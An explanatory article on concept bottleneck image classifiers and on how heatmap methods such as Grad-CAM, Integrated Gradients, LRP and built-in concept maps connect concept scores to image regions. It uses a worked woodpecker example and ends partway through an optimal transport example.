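# Concept bottleneck models and the question of which image region drives a prediction

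## How a concept bottleneck model classifies an image

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is an image classifier that works in two steps. It first gives the image a score for each concept on a fixed list, such as "curved beak" or "red crown", and then predicts the class, such as the species of a bird, from those scores alone. The scores form a layer in which each number is named, so a person can read and overwrite them. An ordinary neural network goes from pixels to class through layers of unnamed numbers, which a person can't read to learn why it predicted "woodpecker".

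Some systems for recognising faces and animals already worked through human-chosen attributes in 2009, before the term "concept bottleneck model" existed. Networks that skipped the attributes soon overtook them, which left the impression that readable concepts reduce accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the design with modern networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and tried it on two tasks, grading arthritis in knee x-rays and naming birds in photographs. They took an existing network, resized one layer to have one unit per concept, and added a training penalty that pulls each unit towards its concept. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) liken this to the "localist" representations of early neural network research in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*.

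The concept predictor g turns the image x into concept scores c = g(x), and the class head f turns those scores into a prediction y = f(c), so the whole model is y = f(g(x)). The bottleneck is the rule that x can affect y only through c. Two photographs with identical concept scores therefore get the same class, however different they look. The concept predictor is much more complex than the class head. In Koh and colleagues' bird model, g is Inception-v3, a deep image network, and f is a single linear layer that only multiplies and adds.

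### A worked example

Suppose a model has three concepts and gives a photograph the scores 0.9 for red crown, 0.2 for curved beak and 0.7 for striped wing. The scores are unbounded, so 0.9 is not a probability and another photograph might get 3 or −1. For one species, say a woodpecker, the class head has the weights 2.0, −1.0 and 1.5 and no constant term (bias). The woodpecker's class score is then

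(2.0 × 0.9) + (−1.0 × 0.2) + (1.5 × 0.7) = 1.8 − 0.2 + 1.05 = 2.65

The head computes a total like this for every species and predicts the species with the highest one. The sum shows that the red crown contributed most to the woodpecker's total, the striped wing came second, and the trace of a curved beak counted slightly against it. Because the head performs this same calculation, a reader can also work out exactly how a different score would have changed the total. With a wing score of zero, for example, it would have been 1.60. The weights are the same for every photograph, so they also show in general what the model treats as evidence for a woodpecker.

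In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) rescale each concept score to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training images, then multiply it by its weight to get the concept's contribution. For one photograph of a red-headed woodpecker, the largest contribution came from "a red head". The absence of a "rosy breast" also added to the total, because that concept had a negative score and a negative weight.

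The sum doesn't show where in the photograph the striped wing was. The 0.7 might come from bars on the wing, from the stripes of the bark behind the bird, or from the red crown, if birds with that crown usually have such wings. Each would add the same 1.05 to the sum.

### The bird photographs and their labels

Training g requires concept labels, and most CBM research takes them from one dataset, CUB. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes how 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species were gathered from Flickr, then filtered and annotated by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers answered questions about 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups; the belly colour group, for example, has 15 options. Most attributes describe the colour, pattern or shape of one body part. Five workers per image also marked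 the positions of 15 parts, and the median of their clicks for each part became its final position. Researchers can use these positions to check whether the evidence for a wing concept lies near a wing.

The attribute labels are less reliable than the part positions. Each came from a single worker, usually not a birder, and workers disagreed about details such as whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues reduced this noise by taking a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crow photographs are labeled "black wings", every crow photograph gets that label. They then kept only the attributes present in at least 10 species, which reduced the number of attributes from 312 to 112. Nearly all later work on CBMs uses this version of the labels.

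The vote replaces the original per-image labels with class-level labels, which are identical for every image of a species. A bird whose legs are hidden in the grass is still labelled with its species' leg colour, and a female can be labelled with the male's plumage. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared the two sets of labels in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* and found that they agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Including only answers that the workers marked as certain raised this to just 84%, so workers' uncertainty explains little of the disagreement. With class-level labels, a network could also in principle get a perfect concept score by recognising the species, without looking at the parts. The knee x-rays are different because radiologists labelled each one individually.

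Caltech, which hosts the CUB dataset, warns that CUB's test photographs may overlap with ImageNet, the large image collection on which researchers commonly pretrain their networks. Koh and colleagues' bird models started from a network pretrained on ImageNet.

### Three ways to train the two parts

An image has concept labels a and true class t. The concept loss measures how far the scores g(x) are from a, summed over concepts, and the class loss measures how far the prediction is from t. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining the two losses, along with an ordinary network that ignores the concept labels. They reported the errors below on CUB test photographs.

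| Training | What it minimises over the training images | Species error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | g: concept loss of g(x) against a. f: class loss of f(a) against t | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | g as in independent training. Then f: class loss of f(g(x)) against t | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | f and g together: class loss of f(g(x)) + λ × concept loss of g(x) | 19.9% | 3.1% |
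| Ordinary network | f and g together: class loss of f(g(x)) only | 17.5% | – |

In independent training, the class head f is trained only on true concept labels, so its weights reflect how the concepts, as the annotators used them, relate to the class. In use, it receives the imperfect scores of g instead. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) lists this train–test mismatch as one drawback of independent training. Sequential training removes the mismatch by fitting f to the scores that g produces. Joint training also uses the species labels to update g, and the number λ sets the balance between the concept and class losses. As λ shrinks towards zero, the model becomes an ordinary network, and as λ grows without limit, it approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues used 0.01 for the birds and 1 for the x-rays.

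Joint training closes most of the accuracy gap to the ordinary network. This may be because the scores carry class information beyond what the named concepts express, a problem known as leakage. The concept errors of around 3% should be judged against the imbalance in the labels. Koh and colleagues report roughly nine absent concepts for each present one, so a model that always answered "absent" would be wrong only about 10% of the time.

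The modes also differ in what passes from g to f. For each concept, g computes an unbounded number, the logit, which the sigmoid function can convert to a probability between 0 and 1. A model with soft scores passes the logit or the probability to the class head, whereas a model with hard scores first rounds the probability to 0 or 1. With hard scores, the class head receives 1 for "striped wing" whether the probability was 0.7 or 0.95. Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird models passed on logits, as in the worked example. When they switched the joint model to probabilities, its species error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

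### Correcting a concept

Because the class depends only on the scores, a person can change a score and let the head recompute the class, which is called an intervention. This makes sense when the concept is easier to judge than the class. For example, most people can tell whether a bird has black wings, but few can name the species. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) uses the example of black wings.

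In the example above, the woodpecker's total is 2.65. A rival species with weights 0.5, 3.0 and 1.0 for the same three concepts totals 0.45 + 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.75, so the model predicts woodpecker. If a user sees that the beak in the photograph is plainly curved and raises that score from 0.2 to 1.0, the woodpecker's total drops to 1.85, the rival's rises to 4.15, and the prediction changes. Users can also edit concepts to ask what-if questions. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a black bird with a black beak that a model calls a crow. Changing only its size, from medium to large, may change the answer to raven.

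A logit has no obvious "true" value to substitute, so Koh and colleagues set it to the 95th percentile of its training values if the concept was present and to the 5th if it was absent. They simulated human experts with the dataset's own labels, correcting related concepts together (such as all the wing colours). Species accuracy rose substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups. On the x-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error in the arthritis grade, on a scale from 0 to 3, from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independently trained models gained the most, as one would expect, since their heads had learned from true labels. One x-ray model, trained jointly with a very small λ, got slightly worse when given the correct concept values because its units didn't correspond closely enough to the concepts they were named after.

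Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic because they assume that experts never err and that all birds of a species share the same attributes. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), models with hard scores started with much lower accuracy than the paper's proposed soft models and improved slowly over the first few corrections, but they reached high accuracy once most concepts were correct.

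### Variants

Concept labels are expensive to collect, and a hundred or so concept scores may be too few to tell the classes apart. The variants discussed most often each address at least one of these problems.

A concept embedding model (CEM), designed by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, widens the bottleneck by representing each concept as a vector. For each concept, the network computes one vector for "present", one for "absent", and a probability p that the concept is present. It mixes these as p × (present vector) + (1 − p) × (absent vector), and the class head receives the mixed vectors of all concepts joined end to end. To correct a concept, a user sets p to 1 or 0, which leaves only the matching vector. Users can still read the probabilities, but because the vectors change from image to image, users can't recompute the class score from the probabilities alone, which was possible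 in the 2.65 example.

Post-hoc CBMs are built on a trained network, which stays unchanged. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) take 50 pairs of images with and without a concept, find the flat boundary that best separates their feature vectors, and use the direction perpendicular to that boundary as the concept's vector. An image's concept score is how far its features extend along that direction. If there are no example images, the vector can come from the text half of CLIP, a vision-language model that places pictures and phrases in one shared space. A sparse linear head, with most of its weights at zero, then predicts the class from the concept scores. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the original network had an accuracy of 70.1% and the post-hoc CBM 52.0%. A hybrid version raised accuracy to 68.0% by adding a path that bypasses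 the concepts and goes directly from the features to the class.

Post-hoc methods also depend on the trained network already representing the concepts. Koh and colleagues tested this by fitting linear probes for the CUB concepts to an ordinary bird classifier. The probes had an F1 score, which gives no credit for correctly reported absences, of 0.77, compared with 0.92 for models that had learned the concepts directly.

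Label-free CBMs, introduced by Oikarinen and colleagues, need no human concept labels. The method prompts the language model GPT-3 for the features that matter in recognising each class, discards phrases that are too long or too close to a class name, and uses CLIP to measure how well each remaining phrase fits each training image. A linear layer on top of an existing network then learns to reproduce those measurements, and the method removes concepts that the layer reproduces badly. The head keeps 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. This method extended CBMs to ImageNet, with 72% accuracy against 76% for the ordinary network. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that the part before the bottleneck remains "mostly a black box".

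A model can classify images accurately even if concept scores obtained in these ways do not measure the concepts they are named after. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept vectors with the same number of random directions and got similar accuracy on CIFAR-100. For a task using synthetic pictures of coloured shapes, they trained one post-hoc CBM's concepts on images that looked quite different from those in the task. Its learned class head still classified every picture correctly. When they replaced that head with one that applied the correct rule from concepts to classes, accuracy on the same scores fell to 21%. The learned head had evidently relied on information in the scores other than the concepts they were labelled with, such as "red" or "striped". Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) observe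 in *CBM-Bench* that researchers still mostly judge CBMs by class and concept accuracy.

### Two links to explain

Explaining a CBM's answer means explaining two links, from image to concept and from concept to class. With a linear head and plain scores, the second link is the arithmetic above, which anyone can check. The first link runs through a deep network that is no easier to interpret than any other. Saralajew and colleagues point out that a failure in the first link also damages corrections. If the "curved beak" score has been tracking the look of the whole species, the head has learned to treat that score as species evidence. A user who corrects the score after inspecting the beak then supplies a number with a different meaning from the one the head learned.

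The usual tool for the first link is a heatmap, which gives each image location a value for its supposed contribution to a score. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of explanations that are useful for judging heatmaps. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, so a heatmap is faithful to the extent that it matches what the score depends on. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

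A heatmap can be plausible but unfaithful to the model. Suppose the heatmap for "striped wing" highlights the wing, but painting over the wing leaves the score at 0.7, while painting over the head lowers it to 0.1. Most people would accept this heatmap because it looks right. A heatmap that highlighted the head would describe the model more accurately, even though it would look like a mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending together with a persuasive but false explanation of it, which they think may be worse than any other combination.

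Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*) drew saliency maps for the concept "wing pattern" in CBMs trained on CUB and found them spread over the entire bird. Such a map is implausible, but it could still be faithful if the network really uses the entire bird. The mapping method could also be at fault, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing methods may be ill-suited to concept bottlenecks. Inspecting the map cannot settle which explanation is right. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, and that "inherently interpretable" models, a description often applied to CBMs, should be tested in the same way as any others. They expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, so they ask how faithful it is, for which models and on which inputs.

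## How heatmaps connect a concept score to image regions

An attribution method can compute a concept's heatmap after training, for a model that was built without one. Other models have a built-in heatmap, which consists of values they compute to get the concept score.

Both approaches rely on the position information in image networks. The later layers of a typical network hold a coarse grid, often 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 locations, with a list of numbers called a feature vector at each location. Each feature vector represents a small square of the image, called a patch. Most CBMs then merge the whole grid into one vector, usually by averaging, and compute the concept scores from that vector. This merging step, called pooling, removes the position information.

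### Attribution methods

The simplest attribution method uses the gradient. For a concept score c and a pixel value xᵢ, the gradient ∂c/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the score changes when the pixel changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how important the pixel is. A deep network isn't linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradients. Each pixel has three colour channels, so they keep the largest value:

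heat at a pixel = maximum over its colour channels of |∂c/∂xᵢ|

Simonyan and colleagues used the formula to explain class scores, but it works for any output of a network. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2023) applies it and two of the methods below to the concept scores of CBMs.

A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in a pixel, which can differ greatly from how much that pixel contributed. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input x, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. A concept probability similarly flattens out as it nears 1, so the gradient can be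 almost zero at the pixels of an unmistakably striped wing.

Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the image x with a baseline x′, usually a black image, and averages the gradients along the straight line between the two:

contribution of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂c/∂xᵢ on the line from x′ to x

In the one-input example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. The contributions always add up to c(x) − c(x′), a property called completeness. Computing them takes 20 to 300 passes through the network.

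The map depends on the baseline because the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero wherever the photograph matches it. With a black baseline, a perfectly black pixel gets no credit, even when the concept is "black wing" and the bird is a crow. Completeness also allows more than one way to divide the credit. For the function min(x₁, x₂) with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while an older method from the economics of cost sharing gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either. They and others have proved that Integrated Gradients is the only method with certain sets of desirable properties. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each of these proofs fixes the type of attribution and the path in advance.

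Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, starts with the score and works backwards. At each layer it divides a unit's relevance R among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one supplied. If unit i has the value zᵢ and a connection of weight wᵢⱼ to unit j, it receives from j

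Rⱼ × zᵢwᵢⱼ / (sum of zₕwₕⱼ over all units h that feed j)

A unit's relevance is the total it receives from the units above it. According to *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), the relevance summed over each layer stays the same down to the pixels, as long as the layers have no bias terms.

Bach and colleagues define LRP by this conservation of relevance and stress that many rules satisfy it, including some that make little sense. The alpha-beta rule, an alternative to the proportional rule, shares α times the relevance among the positive contributions and −β times the relevance among the negative ones, with α − β = 1. The two rules can give very different results for the woodpecker's class score of 2.65, to which the crown contributed 1.8, the beak −0.2 and the wing 1.05.

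| Rule | Red crown | Curved beak | Striped wing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1.80 | −0.20 | 1.05 | 2.65 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 1.67 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 2.65 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 3.35 | −2.65 | 1.95 | 2.65 |

All three conserve the total, but the last gives the faint trace of a curved beak more weight than the striped wing. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) notes that α = 2 and β = 1 produce "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps", which is an argument from plausibility. In one network, Furby and colleagues used α = 1 and β = 0 in the seven convolutional layers nearest the image, the epsilon rule (a variant of the proportional rule) in the next six, and the proportional rule itself in the top three layers.

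Grad-CAM stops at the feature grid instead of going back to the pixels. Write Aⱼ(p) for the j-th number in the feature vector at location p. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute

αⱼ = average over all locations p of ∂c/∂Aⱼ(p)

heat at p = max(0, sum over j of αⱼ × Aⱼ(p))

The weight αⱼ measures how strongly feature j raises the score, averaged over the picture. The map adds up the features at each location with these weights and sets negative totals to zero, since Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to show only what raises the score. Without that last step, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the object. Because the gradients are averaged, a feature that raises the score in one place and lowers it in another can end up with a weight near zero. The map is only as fine as the grid, 14 by 14 in the networks they used, and has to be enlarged to cover the image.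 A variant, Guided Grad-CAM, multiplies the enlarged map by a pixel-level gradient map to recover detail.

These methods can give substantially different results for the same model. Alshami and colleagues measured how much of each concept's positive heat fell inside its labelled region. For ordinary CBMs trained on CUB, the share was 28% with Grad-CAM, 65% with Guided Grad-CAM and 22% with Input×Gradient, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient. The models were the same each time, so the differences come entirely from the attribution method. The ranking of CBM designs also changed with the method.

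### Maps that the model computes itself

SALF-CBM, from *Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025), keeps the spatial grid through the concept layer and pools afterwards, so it produces a map for every concept before it computes any scores. Training these maps requires a target for every concept at every location, which would be very expensive to collect by hand. Benou and Riklin Raviv get the targets from CLIP, which label-free CBMs also use.

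They place a 7-by-7 grid over each training image and make 49 copies, each with a red circle of radius 32 pixels drawn around a different grid point. Earlier work had found that a red circle shifts CLIP's representation of an image towards whatever is inside the circle. For each copy, they compute the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the copy and for a phrase such as "striped wing". They use that similarity as the target for the concept at the circled location.

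A single linear layer then learns to reproduce these targets from the feature vectors of a pretrained network. It applies the same weights at every location and has no bias term. The training loss compares the map values with the targets across all training images, and cubes both so that strong matches count most. The model pools each map into one concept score, and a sparse linear head predicts the class from these scores. After training, the model runs without CLIP or the circles.

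CLIP still processes the whole image when it scores a circled copy. Benou and Riklin Raviv see the preserved context as an advantage, but it means that a high target at the wing may partly reflect the rest of the bird.

### The class score as a sum over locations

If the pooling step is an average and the class head is linear, the maps account for the class score exactly. Let eₖ(p) be the value of concept k's map at location p, N the number of locations, vₖ the head's weight for concept k, and d the head's bias. The concept score is the average of eₖ(p) over all locations, so

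class score = d + sum over k of vₖ × (1/N) × (sum over p of eₖ(p))

= d + sum over p and k of vₖ × eₖ(p) / N

The second line only changes the order of the additions. Each term is the contribution of one concept at one location, and the terms and the bias add up exactly to the class score.

In the woodpecker example, the concept scores were 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, and the model's head had weights of 2.0, −1.0 and 1.5 and no bias. Suppose the scores are averages over a 2-by-2 grid, with the bird's wing in the upper left, its head in the upper right and mostly bark below.

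| Location | Red crown map | Curved beak map | Striped wing map | Contribution to class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.825 |
| Upper right | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.525 |
| Lower left | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2375 |
| Lower right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0625 |
| Average (maps) or total | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.65 |

The upper-left contribution, for instance, is (2.0 × 0.2 − 1.0 × 0.1 + 1.5 × 2.0) / 4 = 0.825. The table also breaks down the wing score of 0.7 into 0.5 from the upper left, 0.1 from the head's location and 0.1 from the two lower locations combined. Some models, including SALF-CBM, standardise the concept scores before the classification head. The sum stays exact because standardising only rescales the weights and adds a constant.

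Some ordinary CBMs also have such maps, even if nobody displays them. Averaging the feature vectors and then applying a linear layer gives the same result as applying the layer at each location and then averaging, so any CBM that averages its grid and computes each concept score with one linear layer can be decomposed this way. The CBMs of Furby and colleagues can't be decomposed this way because they have three fully connected layers between the grid and the concept scores.

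### Grad-CAM on an averaged map

For models of this type, Grad-CAM adds nothing to the map. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, show this for EA-CBM, a model that they train on marked image regions. Each map value comes from the feature vector F(p) through the concept's weights wₖ and bias bₖ:

eₖ(p) = wₖ · F(p) + bₖ

Since the concept score is the average of these values, its gradient with respect to F(p) is wₖ/N at every location. Averaging the gradients over locations, as Grad-CAM does, leaves them unchanged. The heat at p is therefore

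max(0, wₖ · F(p)) / N = max(0, eₖ(p) − bₖ) / N

Apart from the constant factor 1/N, this is the positive part of the map after subtracting the bias.

Suppose the "striped wing" map in the example includes a bias of 0.35. Subtracting it from 2.0, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 leaves 1.65, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.25, which Grad-CAM displays as 1.65, 0.05, 0 and 0. The viewer sees a bright wing and an empty lower half. This picture omits the bias, which supplies half of the 0.7 score whatever the photograph shows. It also omits the slight reduction in the score from features in the lower half. With no bias and no negative values, Grad-CAM and the built-in map would look the same.

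### Maximum pooling and ProtoCBM

In *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) suspect that average pooling is part of the problem with CBMs. It mixes features from the whole image, which they think makes it easy for a concept to learn from the wrong region. Their model, ProtoCBM, takes the maximum instead.

ProtoCBM has 2,000 prototypes, which are learned vectors intended to represent parts of objects. It compares each prototype with the feature vector at every location to produce a similarity map, then keeps only the map's highest value. A linear layer turns these 2,000 values into concept scores.

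With maximum pooling, only the location with the highest value in a concept map affects the concept score. If the model in the woodpecker example took the maximum of each map, the concept scores would be 3.0, 0.5 and 2.0, and the class score would be 6.0 − 0.5 + 3.0 = 8.5. The upper right would contribute 5.5 of this and the upper left 3.0. The lower-left wing value could rise from 0.3 to 1.9 without changing either the wing score or the class score. A heatmap of the full wing map would still colour that location, although an accurate one would show a single bright point. Removing the highest wing value would lower the wing score from 2.0 to 0.4, not to zero, because the second-highest value would become the maximum.

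ProtoCBM's own heatmaps differ even more from the computation behind the concept score. To display a concept, Huang and colleagues average the full similarity maps of the ten prototypes that contribute most positively to it. These maps come from inside the model, but their average includes locations other than each prototype's maximum, ignores differences in weight among the ten, and leaves out the other 1,990 prototypes, including any that count against the concept.

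One of ProtoCBM's training terms also acts directly on these heatmaps, pulling their centres together for concepts about the same body part and pushing them apart for concepts about different parts. This requires a list of which concepts belong to which part, but no labels for where the parts are in each image.

### Other steps that break the sum

When a sigmoid sits between the concept score and the head, the contributions of the locations in a heatmap still add up to the concept's logit, but not to the probability that the head receives. Suppose one location contributes 0.5 to the logit. Removing it lowers the probability from 0.67 to 0.55 if the logit is 0.7, but only from 0.95 to 0.92 if the logit is 3.0. A location's effect on the probability therefore depends on what all the other locations contribute.

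Some models produce maps that look like a decomposition of the class score but aren't one. In SL-CBM (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a linear layer computes a map for each concept, and the heatmap for a class is the sum of these maps weighted by the class head. However, the concept scores come from a cross-attention module, which combines the maps with a second set of concept similarities computed from a summary of the whole image. The weighted sum of the maps therefore need not match the class score. Zhang and colleagues describe the maps as inherently tied to the model's reasoning, which is true in the sense that the maps feed into the scores. DOT-CBM, which matches patches to concepts by optimal transport, also has built-in maps.

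### How well SALF-CBM performs

SALF-CBM loses little accuracy by keeping the grid. Benou and Riklin Raviv compared it with the original networks and with label-free CBMs on CUB, ImageNet and the scene dataset Places365.

| Model | Class head | CUB | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | Sparse | 75.96% | 38.46% | 74.35% |
| Label-free CBM | Sparse | 74.31% | 43.68% | 71.95% |
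| SALF-CBM | Sparse | 74.35% | 46.73% | 75.32% |
| Original network | Dense | 76.70% | 48.56% | 76.13% |
| SALF-CBM | Dense | 76.21% | 49.38% | 76.26% |

The advantage over label-free CBMs is clear on the two larger datasets and negligible on CUB. The lead over the original network on ImageNet is small and depends on tuning. Accuracy with a sparse head ranged from 74.17% to 75.32% across nine combinations of grid size and circle radius, and the lowest accuracy was just below that of the original network.

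Benou and Riklin Raviv also tested the maps on segmentation, the task of outlining an object. They split each heatmap into object and background and compared the result with hand-made outlines for 4,276 ImageNet pictures. SALF-CBM labelled 76.9% of pixels correctly, against 73.0% for FullGrad, the best of six attribution methods, and 71.3% for Grad-CAM. Its overlap between predicted and true outlines was also higher, at 58.3% against FullGrad's 55.8%. FullGrad did better on mean average precision, which is calculated from the heat values before any cut-off, with 88.4% against 85.3%.

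This test used a separately trained SALF-CBM whose concepts were whole classes, phrased as "An image of a {class}". The result therefore applies to entire objects, not parts such as wings or beaks. It also measures agreement with human outlines, which is evidence of plausibility. On two datasets with small object parts, Alshami and colleagues found that the regions SALF-CBM's maps highlighted for one concept had little in common from image to image.

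SALF-CBM also lets a user edit a concept in one region of the image. In Benou and Riklin Raviv's example, the model mistook a traffic light for a parking meter, and the maps showed mainly sign-related concepts at the lights. The researchers added 1 to the maps for "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" in that region, and the prediction changed to traffic light.

If editing a map changes the class score, the class head responds to the maps, which the design guarantees. The change is weaker evidence that the edited region matters. If the pooling is an average, adding 1 to any one cell of the "striped wing" map in the 2-by-2 example raises the wing score by 0.25 and the class score by 0.375. A global correction that raises the wing score by 0.25 has the same effect on the class.

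### From feature vectors to pixels

The exact sum is over feature vectors, not pixels. In the example, the feature vector at the upper left contributes 0.5 to the wing score. Many layers computed that vector, and they may have mixed in information from other parts of the photograph, such as the colour of the crown. Yan and colleagues therefore treat a well-placed map and real dependence on the region as separate goals. Enlarging the grid to the size of the image hides the difference, because the heatmap's colour then appears to belong to the pixels underneath.

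Huang and colleagues acknowledge that deep networks don't guarantee this match between grid and image, so they added two training terms to encourage it. The first requires pairs of locations to be about as similar in the last layer as in an early layer, which is closer to the pixels. The second requires the feature grid to flip or rotate when the image does. The second term doesn't rule out mixing between locations, since a grid can rotate with the image even if every vector in it contains information about the whole bird.

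## Inversion heatmaps from optimal transport

The class head of a CBM shows how much each concept contributed to a prediction, but not which region of the image produced the concept scores. Xie, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Fine-Grained Visual-Concept Relations by Disentangled Optimal Transport Concept Bottleneck Models*, designed DOT-CBM to show this without a separate attribution method. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving quantities from a set of sources to a set of destinations at the lowest total cost. In DOT-CBM, the sources are image patches and the destinations are concepts. The solution is a table with one row per patch and one column per concept. A concept's column, laid out over the image, is its inversion heatmap.

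Xie and colleagues began with Grad-CAM maps of existing CBMs, where the heat for a local concept such as "head" often fell on the background, spread over the whole animal, or landed on a different body part. They attribute this to two causes. Ordinary CBMs predict every local concept from a single vector for the whole image, so nothing ties a concept to a region. Training images also contain regular pairings, such as seabirds with water, and a network can learn to treat one as a sign of the other. This diagnosis assumes that the Grad-CAM maps are accurate, but the mapping method could itself be at fault.

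### Making patches and phrases comparable

DOT-CBM gets its patch vectors from DINOv2, a pretrained vision transformer. This type of network cuts the image into square patches and exchanges information between them at every layer. Each image is 252 pixels wide and each patch is 14, which gives an 18-by-18 grid of 324 patches. DINOv2 also outputs one vector for the whole image. CLIP's text encoder turns each concept phrase into a vector. Two small trainable networks, called adapters, then convert the patch and concept vectors so that the model can compare them.

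A language model generates the concept phrases. According to Xie, Zeng and colleagues' supplementary material (2025), the list has twice as many concepts as classes, so 400 for the 200 species of CUB. The language model also provides class-level labels by answering whether each class usually has each concept. DOT-CBM therefore learns without information about where a concept appears or whether it is visible in a particular photograph.

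Xie and colleagues found that DINOv2's vectors for patches on the same object are very similar, which helps to find the object but not to tell its parts apart. They therefore add a training penalty on similar patches. Write pᵢ for the adapted vector of patch i and sᵢ for its saliency, which is the dot product of DINOv2's patch vector and its whole-image vector. The penalty is

average over pairs of patches i and h of sᵢ × sₕ × cos(pᵢ, pₕ)

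The patch penalty uses the cosine between pairs of patch vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The saliencies give the most weight to pairs in the foreground. A second penalty, the average cosine between pairs of concept vectors, separates the concepts in the same way. The word "disentangled" in the model's name refers to these two losses. The patch penalty does not use part boundaries, so it pushes apart two patches of the same wing as well as a wing patch and a head patch.

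### Matching as a transport problem

The cost of matching patch i to concept j is the cosine distance between their vectors:

dᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(pᵢ, tⱼ)

where tⱼ is the concept's adapted vector. The cost is 0 for a perfect match, 1 for unrelated vectors and 2 for opposite ones. Each patch has a fixed amount θᵢ to send, and each concept has a fixed amount γⱼ to receive. The transport plan Q contains the amounts qᵢⱼ that go from each patch to each concept. DOT-CBM looks for the plan that minimises

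sum over i and j of qᵢⱼ × dᵢⱼ − ε × H(Q)

subject to the rules that no amount is negative, that row i adds up to θᵢ and that column j adds up to γⱼ. H(Q) is the entropy of the plan, −(sum of qᵢⱼ log qᵢⱼ), which is larger when the plan spreads the amounts more evenly. The constant ε sets how much evenness counts relative to cost.

The entropy term makes the problem much faster to solve. Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, showed that with this term the best plan always has the form

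qᵢⱼ = uᵢ × exp(−dᵢⱼ / ε) × vⱼ

with one multiplier uᵢ per row and one multiplier vⱼ per column. An algorithm published by Sinkhorn and Knopp in 1967 finds the multipliers. It rescales every row to its required total, then every column, and repeats until both sets of totals are right. Cuturi measured speeds several orders of magnitude above those of standard transport solvers.

### A small problem solved by hand

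In an example with three patches from the woodpecker photograph (wing, head and bark) and two concepts, the bark has less mass to send because its saliency is low. Each concept must receive a mass of 0.5.

| Patch | Amount to send | Cost to "striped wing" | Cost to "red crown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Head | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Bark | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Without the entropy term, the optimal plan sends all of the wing's 0.4 to "striped wing" and all of the head's 0.4 to "red crown". Each concept still lacks 0.1, which the bark supplies. The total cost is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34.

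With ε = 0.3, the factor exp(−d / 0.3) is 0.513 for a cost of 0.2, 0.069 for 0.8 and 0.050 for 0.9. The wing's row starts as 0.513 and 0.069, which add to about 0.583. Multiplying both by 0.4 / 0.583 gives 0.352 and 0.048, and the head's row has the same two values in reverse order. The bark's two equal entries become 0.1 each.

| Patch | "Striped wing" | "Red crown" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing | 0.352 | 0.048 | 0.4 |
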